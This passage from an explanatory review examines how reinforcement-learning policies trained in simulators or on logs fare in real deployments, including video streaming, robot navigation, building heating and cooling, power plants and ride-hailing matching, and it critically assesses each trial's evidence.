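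On Puffer, both versions of Gelato were still ahead of Fugu in March 2025. But on the new servers, Gelato with Plume spent 3.8 times as much time stalled as Fugu, and Gelato without Plume spent 3.6 times as much. In São Paulo, both versions stalled more than 3 per cent of the time. Buffer-based control, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu on the new servers, but with worse picture quality. Fugu's results also varied by location, but much less than Gelato's.

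The study covers only 510 hours of viewing, 20 of them in Mumbai, and the average session lasted less than three minutes, so the results mostly describe the beginning of a video. A 15 per cent difference would be undetectable with so little data, but a nearly fourfold difference is much harder to attribute to chance. The shorter sessions may explain some of the contrast with Puffer, but they can't explain why Gelato did worse than Fugu, because both had the same kind of sessions.

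Hoffman and colleagues also think that Puffer's audience no longer represents viewers even in the United States. The version of Fugu with fixed weights stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019. They suggest that people with poor connections gave up on the site, leaving an audience that is easier to serve. Faster home internet could also explain the drop. Either way, a policy trained on recent Puffer traces would get less practice with bad connections.

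Recent work also points to the choice of traces as a source of failure. *ReForge* (2026) tested Pensieve and three rule-based controllers in a real browser player over a connection that replayed recorded speeds. The controllers ranked in the same order as in the simulator, with Pensieve last. This suggests that the simulated player is accurate enough for comparing controllers, at least when the network conditions are the same. Choosing suitable conditions is harder. *NSMA* (2026) argues that neither the name of a trace collection nor its usual statistics predicts how difficult the collection will be for a policy trained on other traces.

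### Robots that slid along walls

Simulators can also be misleading for robots that move around buildings. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) examined Habitat, a simulator used for a public competition in robot navigation. A policy had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building using a camera and its own position.

Nine policies trained only in simulation were tested on the same routes in a simulator and in a real laboratory room. The room had three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, each scanned into the simulator. The real runs, on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot, took about 40 hours. With settings taken from a competition, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the simulated rates predicted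 the real ones perfectly and 0 that they didn't help predict them.

Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games do this because it makes movement smoother for human players. The policies learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts around corners. The competition's score rewarded short paths, and Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if that line passed through a wall. A policy could therefore appear to take a shorter route than any real robot could. On the real LoCoBot, a bump sensor stopped the robot as soon as it touched an obstacle.

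Kadian and colleagues then varied whether robots in the test simulator could slide and how much random error their movements contained. With sliding off and no random error, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best of 22 combinations of these settings using the same nine policies. They were also surprised that adding no error worked best, since real robots never move exactly as commanded. They suspect that their model of the error didn't match the error in real robots' movements.

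The experiment is stronger evidence that the simulator overestimated policies' performance than that training with sliding produced bad policies. On a 0-to-1 score combining success with path length, three policies trained with sliding scored between 0.56 and 0.66 in larger simulated buildings while sliding was allowed, but only 0.32 to 0.36 once it was off. In the real room, the sliding-trained policy that used only colour images scored 0.61, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for two colour-only policies trained without sliding. Those two had also trained with random movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. But it shows that a policy that exploits a simulator's mistake can still be the best available choice for the real robot.

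Researchers have since corrected this error. For example, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off so that its policies could not benefit from it.

### Finding a couch in a stranger's home

Sensing caused a larger failure in a harder navigation task. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with a colour and depth camera, in six homes it had never seen. The robot had to find an object of a given type, such as a couch or potted plant, and stop within a metre of it.

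The study compared three systems. The *end-to-end* system was one large network that turned camera images and object labels directly into movements. The *modular* system first built a map that showed obstacles and recognised objects. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation then chose where on the map to search, and a conventional planner steered the robot there. The *classical* system used the same map but always explored the nearest unknown area.

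Each system made 60 attempts in the real homes. The modular system succeeded in 90 per cent of them, up from 81 per cent in simulation, and the classical system in 80 per cent, up from 78. The paper reports that the end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in the homes.

Those last two figures belong to different policies, however. Before the main test, Gervet and colleagues tried four end-to-end policies in one home to find the best one. For comparison, the table includes the other two systems in the same home:

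| System | Success in simulation | Successes in one real home |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, designed for the simulator | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| The same, trained with the real robot's camera settings | 71% | 0 of 10 |
| The same, with object recognition trained on real images | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| The same, trained by imitation without reinforcement learning | 48% | 3 of 10 |
| Modular | 81% | 9 of 10 |
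| Classical | 78% | 9 of 10 |

The policy that did best in simulation, with a score of 77 per cent, found nothing in ten attempts in the real home. The researchers therefore took the fourth policy, which had scored 48 per cent in simulation, to all six homes, where its success rate was 23 per cent, about half its simulated rate.

Among these four policies, every change that lowered the simulated score either improved the real result or left it the same. Each policy had ten attempts, so the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. Gervet and colleagues still take the pattern as a sign that reinforcement learning can fit a policy too closely to the simulator.

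The difference between simulated and real images was much easier to measure. The researchers tested the networks that label objects on both kinds of image. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 out of 1 on simulated images but only 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end policy has to interpret such images at every step, so its errors accumulate over a long search.

The modular system avoids this because its search policy receives only the map. A couch is the same patch of labelled squares in a simulated home as in a real one if the system recognises it, and the recognition network had learned from real photographs. The policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation therefore transferred to real homes. It did somewhat better than the classical rule, although the difference was only six attempts out of 60.

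The simulator was also wrong about which problems would occur. Five of the modular system's six real failures came from the depth camera, whose readings can be distorted by mirrors and television screens. The simulator assumed perfect depth readings. In simulation, more than half of the failures were recognition errors, many of them on badly reconstructed objects, but recognition errors caused no failures in the real homes. An engineer who used the simulator to decide what to improve would probably have worked on object recognition rather than the depth camera. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026), written from the perspective of a farm robot company, also lists conditions that no simulation had predicted, including sensor interference and changing greenhouses.

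### Sorting the failures by cause

Failures in commercial service are harder to explain because outsiders can't rerun the system in its simulator. The robotaxi company Waymo told the US road safety regulator that by 17 November 2025 it had fixed a software fault that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. The regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The inquiry has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so they aren't evidence about training in simulation.

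The experiments allow a more definite classification:

| Main cause | Example | Could live learning correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative workload | Gelato outside the United States | Yes, with enough data from the new places |
| Sensing | End-to-end navigation in real homes | Possibly, but it would need many real images |
| Exploited simulator errors | Navigation policies that slid along walls | Yes, because a real wall stops the robot |
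| Wrong objective | Pensieve's reward for bitrate | No, unless engineers change the reward |

Some failures have several causes. Fugu's emulator-trained copy learned from unrepresentative connections and from an artificial network that responded too simply to its choices. The experiments don't show which problem did more damage. In the experiments of As and colleagues, the Franka arm's failed grasps and the race car's overshooting fit best in the third group, because both came from errors in the simulated physics.

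Unrepresentative workloads are easy to miss because a live test can be unrepresentative in the same way. Gelato passed a year-long randomised trial with real viewers, but both the trial and the training traces came from Puffer. A live training stage on Puffer would have had the same limitation. The test in São Paulo revealed the weakness because it used the connections of people outside Puffer's audience, and the whole study cost only about $500.

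For sensing, the navigation results suggest an alternative to live learning: giving the policy inputs that look the same in simulation and reality. This works only if the task doesn't need the detail those inputs leave out. A map with five-centimetre squares is good enough for finding a couch but too coarse for inserting a peg with two millimetres of clearance.

To detect a wrong objective, engineers have to measure the result they want separately from the reward. On Puffer, buffer-based control sent video at the highest average bitrate, but Fugu had better picture quality.

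## What have live trials in buildings and industrial plants shown?

Heating and cooling seem well suited to two-stage learning because buildings respond slowly and an hour at slightly the wrong temperature rarely does lasting harm. But *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found only four earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in residential buildings. They totaled 43 days of operation, 30 of them in a single Swiss trial. In three of the tests, the policy trained in a simulator first, and in the fourth it learned only on the building.

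Mulayim and colleagues tested their controller, Ibex-RL, for a month in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. Its offline stage used logs instead of a simulator, and a live stage followed. They compared it with a model predictive controller (MPC) with a fixed thermal model that had run in the same house two years earlier.

### Nine numbers to learn

The house dates from the 1920s and has 208 square metres of floor space. An electric heat pump warms it. When the pump can't supply enough heat, resistance heaters add more, but they use far more electricity for the same heat. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C the rest of the time.

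Ibex-RL's policy is not a neural network. It is itself a form of MPC, and learning adjusts the planner's thermal model and its priorities. The model describes how the indoor temperature T changes:

C · dT/dt = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + COP · P_HP + η · P_BH + A · I_sol

C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The first two terms on the right are the heat flowing in from the walls and furniture, which have temperature T_m, and from outdoors. Each flow is negative if the indoor air is warmer than its source. The resistances R_m and R_out determine how easily the heat flows. P_HP and P_BH are the electric power of the heat pump and the backup heaters, while COP and η are the heat each delivers per unit of electricity. I_sol is the strength of the sunshine, and A is the effective area through which it warms the house.

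Every hour, the controller plans the next 24 hours by minimising the sum of

½ · w_T · (T − requested temperature)² + ½ · w_HP · P_HP² + ½ · w_BH · P_BH²

The three weights w set the priority of comfort and the penalty for each kind of heating in the plan. The thermal equation has six more unknowns, so there are nine numbers to learn.

For the offline stage, Mulayim and colleagues used logs from November 2023, when the heat pump simply followed the thermostat. They chose the nine numbers that minimised the average of

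(actual next temperature − predicted temperature)² + λ · (actual power − planned power)²

The first part rewards accurate predictions and the second rewards imitating the existing control. They set λ to 1,000, mainly because close imitation seemed the safest way to begin.

In the live stage, which ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025, the controller made two updates every midnight:

thermal parameters ← thermal parameters − α₁ · ∇(average squared temperature error over the past day)

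weights ← weights + α₂ · ∇(predicted reward of the current plan)

The gradient ∇ points in the direction of fastest increase, and α₁ and α₂ set the step sizes. The first update therefore reduces the prediction error, and the second raises the reward. The reward is the negative of the total cost, which is $0.15 per kilowatt-hour of energy, plus $0.80 per kilowatt of peak power, plus $3 for each hour spent one degree away from the requested temperature.

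The reward penalizes one degree of discomfort for an hour as much as 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity use, which ought to produce a warm house. But it affects the temperature only indirectly, by slightly shifting the weights that determine the plan each night. The reward is also a prediction from the thermal model, so errors in the model affect both updates.

The comfort weight w_T was close to zero after the offline stage, and the house got cold on the first day. Ibex-RL updated its policy every two hours that day, which quickly raised w_T to about 1. This is the trial's best evidence that live learning corrected a fault in the starting policy. But nobody ran the starting policy without updates for comparison, so the trial can't show how much the live stage contributed to the energy savings.

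### Saving energy by lowering the temperature

To correct for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues plotted each day's energy use against the average outdoor temperature and fitted a straight line for each controller. On a day averaging 0 °C, the lines give about 51 kilowatt-hours for the ordinary thermostat, 42 for MPC and 41 for Ibex-RL. The estimated savings were 20.9 per cent for Ibex-RL (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 38 per cent) and 18.1 per cent for MPC (4 to 31 per cent), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

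A second comparison measured energy use relative to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so a controller gained no advantage from keeping the house colder. The savings fell to 8.0 per cent for Ibex-RL and 11.3 per cent for MPC. The two again did not differ significantly, but both clearly used less energy than the thermostat.

More than half of Ibex-RL's saving therefore seems to have come from keeping the house cooler, which the occupants could have done by turning the thermostat down. The average indoor temperature was 18.3 °C with Ibex-RL, 19.1 °C with MPC and 19.9 °C with the thermostat, while the occupants' requests averaged 19.5 °C. A standard comfort formula predicts that 13.5 per cent of people would be dissatisfied with Ibex-RL's temperatures, 9.9 per cent with MPC's and 7.3 per cent with the thermostat's. Practitioners usually accept up to 10 per cent dissatisfied.

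The occupants reported discomfort three times during the Ibex-RL trial, once on the second day and twice in mid-February. During the February reports the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that time, so their discomfort may have been due more to the request than to the controller.

The two controllers also ran in different winters. MPC alternated with the thermostat in early 2023, so both were tested in the same season, with the same household habits and state of repair. Ibex-RL's 2025 results were compared with the same thermostat data, by then two years old. The fitted lines correct for outdoor temperature but not for wind, sunshine or changes in how people used the house. With only 23 usable days for each controller, the 20.9 per cent is a rough figure.

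Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new house would take six engineer-days with Ibex-RL and nine with MPC, including four days in each case for sensors and the thermostat connection. These figures are judgements, not measurements, and assume that logs already exist. The first installations took much longer, and Ibex-RL needed extra attention during the trial because failures in outside services and the measuring equipment interrupted it five times.

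### A thermal model in which sunshine cools the house

The learned parameters are harder to make sense of than the savings. The effective area for sunshine, A, started near zero and turned negative during the live stage, so in the model sunshine cooled the house. The weight on heat-pump power dropped to zero, which Mulayim and colleagues cannot clearly explain. Most of the parameters were still changing when the trial ended.

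The offline data was part of the problem because the thermostat had stayed at nearly the same setting throughout November 2023. When the indoor temperature hardly changes, a well-insulated house with a weak heater and a draughty house with a strong one can produce similar records. In the logs for MPC, the temperature dropped each night and then recovered, which showed how fast the house loses and gains heat.

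A rough calculation shows that the fitted model was far off. Its starting values were 1.07 °C per kilowatt for both resistances and 26.25 °C for the walls and furniture. With those values, a house at 20 °C would lose 18.7 kilowatts to outdoor air at 0 °C and get 5.8 back from the walls and furniture, so the heat pump would have to supply 12.9 kilowatts. But the real house used only about 2.1 kilowatts of electricity on such days. The heat pump would therefore have needed to deliver about six units of heat per unit of electricity, far more than an ordinary air-source heat pump manages at that temperature. Mulayim and colleagues describe the parameters as similar to those of MPC, but MPC's resistance to the outdoors was 2.04 °C per kilowatt, nearly twice as high.

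The thermostat introduced a different fault into the live data. Ibex-RL planned heating power, but the thermostat accepted only a temperature, in steps of half a degree, so the controller sent the temperature predicted for an hour later. Suppose the plan calls for 3 kilowatts and predicts 19.2 °C. The thermostat receives 19 °C. If its own sensor, in another part of the house, already reads 19 °C, the heat pump stays off. The air in the return duct, which Ibex-RL measures, then ends up colder than planned, and the midnight update adjusts the thermal model to fit a shortfall that the thermostat caused.

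Lost commands can cause the same kind of error if the system records them as carried out. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using an hour's data for learning. Ibex-RL also never tried unusual actions to gain information, so the live stage added little of the variety missing from the logs.

The damage stayed limited because the equation still had the right general form, the controller replanned every hour, and a fixed rule blocked settings below 17 °C. This rule worked like the simplest of the action filters described earlier.

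### Cooling plants on alternate days

Lack of variety in the logs caused a similar problem in much larger buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane at two sites, a university and a mix of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site the policy ran the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to switch on.

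The team had no accurate simulator and started from less than a year of logs from Trane's rule-based controller, which kept many settings constant. A set of neural networks trained on these logs predicted energy use well, but their predictions often did not depend on the actions, because the weather and the cooling load explained nearly all the variation in energy use. Such networks are useless for choosing an action.

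Luo and colleagues used tests based on engineering knowledge to find the fault. In one test, they raised or lowered the chilled-water temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as the engineers expected. Splitting the network into parts with carefully chosen inputs brought the predictions closer to those expectations.

These trials had a real live stage. The system retrained its networks every day, and the team favoured data from the days when the learned policy was in control, since these contained more varied actions. At each step the policy generated about 100,000 candidate actions and discarded those likely to break a limit. From the rest it usually took the one with the lowest

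predicted energy use + α × disagreement among the networks

Suppose α is 1, and one action has a predicted power use of 500 kilowatts with a disagreement of 5, while another has 490 with a disagreement of 20. Adding the disagreement gives scores of 505 and 510, so the policy picks the first, more familiar action. To explore, the policy occasionally subtracted the disagreement instead. The scores would then be 495 and 470, and the policy would favour the more uncertain action, which provides more information.

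Luo and colleagues measured the savings by alternating the learned policy and Trane's controller daily for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned policy used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it kept to the temperature and equipment limits about as well as Trane's controller. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger compared with a typical plant's controller.

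The savings grew as the trial went on. Live learning may have contributed, but so may the software faults the team fixed during those months and the cooler autumn weather, in which the policy did better anyway. The team never ran a version that had stopped learning, because each comparison would have taken too long. The trials therefore give good evidence that the whole system saved energy, but weak evidence that daily retraining was the reason.

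### Power stations and server rooms

Two industrial systems from teams led by Xianyuan Zhan rely on offline learning alone. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) aimed to burn coal more efficiently in power stations. They had one to two years of logs from each plant, with readings from more than 700 sensors. Because a furnace is too complex to simulate accurately from physics, they trained a neural network on the logs to predict how the plant responds. The network's structure follows the coal through grinding, burning and steam production.

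The policy was trained on a mixture of logged and predicted data. The method discarded predictions that changed a lot when the input changed slightly, and reduced the reward for situations that were rare in the logs. These precautions are similar to those in the conservative offline methods described earlier.

DeepThermal was deployed in four Chinese power stations, where it displayed recommended settings but didn't operate the valves. Operators decided whether to apply the settings. The design allows for retraining on new logs every few months as equipment wears, which is much less frequent than a live stage that updates every night.

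The savings figures come from tests that mostly lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. At two of the stations, peak gains in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, in one case from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent. Even half a per cent on a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But each figure compares the highest point of a single test with its starting value. There was no similar hour without the recommendations, so changes in the coal or closer attention from the operators could explain some of the gain. The tests show that operators could follow the advice safely for an hour, but they can't establish a yearly saving.

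Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy directly control the fan speeds and cold-water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. They trained it offline using only logs, having rejected simulators because models of the airflow take a lot of calibration and still differ too much from the real rooms. Instead, they built some physics into the network, including which sensors are close to which cooling units. The policy did not learn during operation.

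The data centre's operator first allowed the policy to control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, it never broke a temperature limit. The ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' was 14 to 21 per cent lower than under the conventional controllers.

Most of the saving came from slower fans. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10 per cent slower saves 27 per cent of its energy. The policy made up for the weaker airflow by opening the water valves slightly wider, which can make chillers elsewhere in the building use more energy. The ratio leaves out that energy, so the saving for the whole cooling system was probably somewhat smaller.

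The largest figures also compare the policy controlling all the units in autumn with conventional control in May. A fairer test ran the policy on four units for two weeks in June, then the conventional controllers for the next two weeks. The policy had the better ratio at every level of server load.

On a small test rig with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues also tried conservative Q-learning, which let the air in front of the servers get too warm. The method avoids unfamiliar actions, but this evidently doesn't ensure safe temperatures. If the logged actions brought the air close to the temperature limit, a policy that stays near them can still exceed it.

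### A valve controller that has not yet moved a valve

In *From Data to Valves* (November 2026), Ali, Rehman and colleagues argue for live learning without a simulator. They built a controller for the chilled-water valves of hotel air conditioning. It runs on a small computer inside the building and every five minutes chooses a position for each valve, from 0 per cent (closed) to 100 per cent (open).

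Fixed rules stand between the policy and the valves, and learning can't change them:

- A valve may move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so opening it fully takes at least 50 minutes.
- After a move, the valve holds its position for three cycles, and the system skips changes smaller than 2 points.
- A valve can come under the policy's control only after at least five hours of shadow running with a low enough rate of predicted violations, or if an operator approves it. If the measured rate later reaches 60 per cent, the old controller takes over again.

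Learning takes place at two in the morning. The computer makes up to 10,000 updates, which takes about 45 minutes, using a mixture of the day's records and older ones. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the one in use:

β · ((new valve position − current policy's position) / 0.10)²

With positions written as fractions, a difference of 10 percentage points adds a penalty of β, and a difference of 20 points adds 4β. The training also uses the idea behind Cal-QL to keep the critic's estimates from falling too low. The system then scores the new policy on Sundays it left out of the training data. If the policy passes, its file replaces the old one, and restoring the old file undoes the change.

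Ali and colleagues first used a simulator that looked up similar moments in the hotel's logs. It often got cause and effect wrong. Valves open when rooms are hot, so a program that only looks up past cases can associate an open valve with a hot room and miss that the valve cools it. On 26 of 45 units, the simulator predicted that energy use would fall when the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. The researchers corrected such errors unit by unit, but they would have had to repeat this work at each new site, and the finished policy couldn't adapt. They therefore switched to learning directly from the building's records.

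This second version still gets its starting policy from the old simulator, although Ali and colleagues describe it as simulator-free. It has also run only in shadow mode, so the records contain the existing controller's actions, not the policy's own. Until the policy controls real valves, its nightly training is offline learning on fresh logs. Those logs show what followed each action the old controller took, but not what other actions would have done, which qualifies Ali and colleagues' claim that recorded data are always right about cause and effect.

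No results for comfort or energy exist yet. Since 19 September 2026, a fixed version of the starting policy has been recommending valve positions for 104 units in one hotel. It responds in under 0.2 seconds, and the positions it recommends generally rise with room temperature, as they should. On a type of unit missing from its training, however, its recommendations jump between fully open and fully closed. The energy meter was awaiting repair. Ali and colleagues have set four-week targets for the version that learns every night but have not published interim results.

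A separate network in the same system forecasts temperatures and learns from every new reading. In a replay of three months of data, its average error was between 0.11 and 0.39 °C, depending on the type of unit. The replay shows that continuous learning can stay stable on a small computer. But the network forecasts only five minutes ahead, and most room temperatures hardly change in that time, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well the policy would control the valves.

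### Is it worth building a simulator for each building?

The field evidence doesn't settle whether logs or simulators make the better starting point, because nobody has tested both in the same building with the same live stage. The trials also differ greatly in how well they measured savings:

| Trial | Offline stage | Learning during operation | Basis for the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulayim and colleagues, house | One month of logs | Every night | Thermostat data from another winter |
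| Luo and colleagues, cooling plants | Under a year of logs | Every day | Alternate days for three months |
| Zhan and colleagues, power stations | Logs and a learned model | None in the tests | Before and after, over an hour or so |
| Zhan and colleagues, server rooms | Logs | None | Separate periods with similar server loads |
| Ali and colleagues, hotel valves | Simulator built from logs | Only from the old controller's actions | None yet |

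The alternate-day trials deserve the most weight. The short tests deserve less because modest savings take a long time to measure, as Ali and colleagues calculated for their own planned trial. In a hotel whose energy use they can predict fairly well, measuring a saving of 10 per cent to within about 5 percentage points either way takes four weeks, with only 68 per cent confidence. Measuring a saving of 5 per cent to within about 2.5 points, at the same confidence, takes about four months.

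The cost of a simulator is hard to justify for a single home. Ibex-RL saved about 11 kilowatt-hours on a day at 0 °C, worth $1.60 at the local price. Mulayim and colleagues put the cost of an engineer-day at more than $1,000, so it would take over 600 days at 0 °C to recover the cost of one extra day of work. Ibex-RL needs six engineer-days even without a simulator, which is already far too many for one home.

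In one of the two server rooms, by contrast, the cooling units' power use fell from 37 to 30 kilowatts at nearly the same server load. At the Indiana price, this saves about $26 a day, not counting any extra power the chillers use, and would pay for a day of an engineer's time in under six weeks. A data-centre company could afford a simulator if the simulator improved the policy.

The strongest reason to build a simulator is that logs contain only what has already happened. A record of two mild summers can't show how a cooling system would behave in a heatwave, when a mistake is most dangerous. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training on sensor records together with simulated conditions that had not yet occurred in the company's data centres. Meta chose to train offline because a policy that learned live might overheat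 the servers or break service commitments. Zhan and colleagues also considered live learning dangerous but trusted simulators less. They used logs without a simulator, and their server rooms stayed within limits. However, their logs and trials can't show how the policy would cope with conditions absent from both.

Sharing a simulator among many buildings would lower the cost for each. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (*Building2Building*, 2026) note that each new building normally needs its own simulated copy and that policies rarely transfer between buildings. They generated 6,000 simulated buildings, from single houses to medium-sized offices, with different climates, sizes and equipment. A policy could train on all of them and then adapt to a real building that resembles some of them. This approach applies domain randomisation to entire buildings, and it might give Ibex-RL's successors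 a better start than a month of constant thermostat settings.

The collection is a benchmark and has not yet been tested in a field trial. Few trials provide the data needed to work out whether the approach would pay for itself. Taboga and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 field deployments of building control, which found inconsistent savings and little information about installation costs.

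## What happens when the live environment is people using a service?

People are harder to simulate than machines because they react to how a service treats them. A passenger who waits too long cancels the ride, a driver who keeps getting poor offers logs off, and a programmer who stops trusting an assistant gives it smaller tasks.

People also differ from one another and change over time. The American ride-hailing company Lyft began redesigning its matching system in early 2020, just as the pandemic cut demand for rides. Passengers and drivers then came back at different speeds in different places, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), so logs from 2019 would have been a poor guide to that market.

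People's feedback only approximates what they want. A passenger may complete a trip and still resent the wait, and a programmer may keep code because its fault hasn't shown up yet. A policy that learns from completed trips or kept code treats both as successes.

### Scoring a match between driver and passenger

About every two seconds, the Chinese company DiDi collects the open ride requests and free drivers in a city. Its system scores each possible driver-request pair, and a standard algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total score, giving each driver at most one passenger.

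Matching in batches already beats sending the nearest driver to each passenger in turn. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, driver A is three minutes from the first passenger and driver B is two minutes away, so B gets the job. A minute later a second passenger appears, five minutes from B but ten from A. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total, while the opposite assignment would have taken 8.

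Batching doesn't take into account where the trips leave the drivers, however. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Value Function is All You Need*, add this with a system called V1D3, which scores each pair as

fare + γᵗ · V(destination) − V(driver's location)

V is the amount a driver in that place can expect to earn during the rest of the day, and t is the length of the trip. The score therefore measures how much better off the driver is with the trip than without it.

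Suppose a passenger wants a $15 trip to a district worth $30 after discounting, and two drivers are free, one in the busy centre, where V is $40, and the other in a quiet suburb, where V is $20. The central driver's score is 15 + 30 − 40 = 5, and the suburban driver's is 15 + 30 − 20 = 25. The system sends the suburban driver and keeps the other in the centre, where the next request is likely to come from.

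If two drivers could each reach either of two passengers, this score would not help pair them up. Each driver's location value is subtracted once whichever passenger the driver gets, so both pairings have the same total. The learned values mainly determine which drivers and requests to leave for later. Choosing between pairings requires a factor that depends on the pair, such as the pickup distance or the chance of a cancellation.

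### Learning what a place is worth

V1D3 learns the location values from what drivers go on to earn. In its simplest form, the update after each trip is

V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γᵗV(s′) − V(s))

where s is the driver's location, s′ the destination, r the fare and α the learning rate. If the suburban driver takes the $15 trip and α is 0.1, the target is 45 and the suburb's value rises from 20 to 22.5. A driver who finds no passenger earns nothing and stays nearby. With a discount of 0.99 for the wait, that lowers the value from 20 to 19.98. Values therefore fall where drivers wait and rise where passengers do. When Tang and colleagues added 300 requests in one place over four minutes of a simulated day, as a concert might, the value there rose and then returned to normal as drivers served the crowd.

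Live learning alone knows only what has happened so far that day. V1D3 therefore trains a second value network on about a month of logged trips, with the time of day as an additional input. At the times when demand usually shifts, such as the end of the morning rush, it mixes the two:

V(s) ← ω · V(s) + (1 − ω) · V_history(s, time)

With ω = 0.5, a district that looks worth $20 from today's trips but has usually been worth $40 at this hour gets a value of $30. This value combines the daily pattern, learned from the logs, with anything unusual about today, learned from the live updates.

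Tang and colleagues tested V1D3 only in DiDi's simulator, on weekdays and weekends in three cities. They used a rule that minimises pickup distance as the baseline. On average, total driver income was above this baseline by about 1 per cent with values learned only from logs, 4 per cent with a competing system that learned only live, and 5 per cent with V1D3. These results favour combining learning from logs with live learning, but the live-only system came from another team and may have differed in other ways. The simulator also replays recorded requests and drivers' working hours, so nobody in it can log off because of a bad match.

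*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor, RLW, that drops the logged values because offline training and mixing were hard to maintain at scale. RLW starts all its values at zero and learns on-policy, from the trips that its own matching produces. It matches drivers every two seconds and updates the values every ten seconds.

It also changes the update. DiDi's system can't wait to see whether each trip actually takes place, so it uses the estimated probability p that the trip will be completed:

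V(s) ← V(s) + α · (p · (r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p) · γV(s) − V(s))

For the $15 trip with p = 0.8, ignoring the discount, the target is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40. The suburb's value then rises to 22 instead of 22.5. RLW uses a running average of fares from the same area instead of the actual fare, so that a temporary promotion doesn't distort the values. Its matching score includes the completion probability and a penalty for long pickups, which lets it choose between the pairings that V1D3's score can't distinguish.

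RLW learns its location values live, but it still depends on offline work. A classifier trained on logs provides the completion probabilities, and Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues used a simulator to tune the weight on the fare relative to the location values. The best weight fell from 0.43 in the morning to almost zero at night in one city, and from 0.76 to 0.19 in another. In the morning the learned values are still unreliable, so the system does better by relying more on fares.

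### What the live trials found

Companies test a new version of a matching system by switching a whole city back and forth between it and the old version. Puffer could assign each viewer at random to a version, but users of a matching system share the same streets, so if the new version moved drivers to better places, passengers assigned to the old one would benefit too.

DiDi did this every three hours for two weeks in five cities, comparing a limited version of RLW with its usual short-sighted matching:

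| City | Ride calls | Driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.5 million | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.1 million | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.0 million | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.5 million | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.2 million | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Weighted average | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

The gains come from the large cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that drivers and passengers in small cities are so spread out that sending a nearby driver is already close to the best choice. They give no margins of error, so the small differences may be noise.

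They had also simulated Cities I and II, and they consider the simulator fairly realistic because its results pointed in the same direction as the live ones. In City I, however, the simulator showed income rising by 4.3 per cent, about twice the live figure, and the share of requests that drivers accept rising by 7.1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent live. In City II it was nearly right about income but showed acceptances rising by 3.5 per cent instead of 0.5. Part of the difference arose because the live version lacked some features and had to follow business rules tuned for its rival, but the largest errors were in acceptances, which depend on drivers' decisions.

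The trial may also have understated the benefit. When Lyft turned on its new system, most measures took two to three hours to settle, because the system can only move drivers by giving them trips. Lyft therefore needed periods longer than four hours, but many of DiDi's periods lasted three hours and may have ended while the effect was still building.

DiDi then used RLW across a whole city from late December 2021. A statistical comparison with other cities estimated an improvement of 5.3 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the trial because the measure is an undisclosed mixture of income and service figures, and the system had been running for only a short time.

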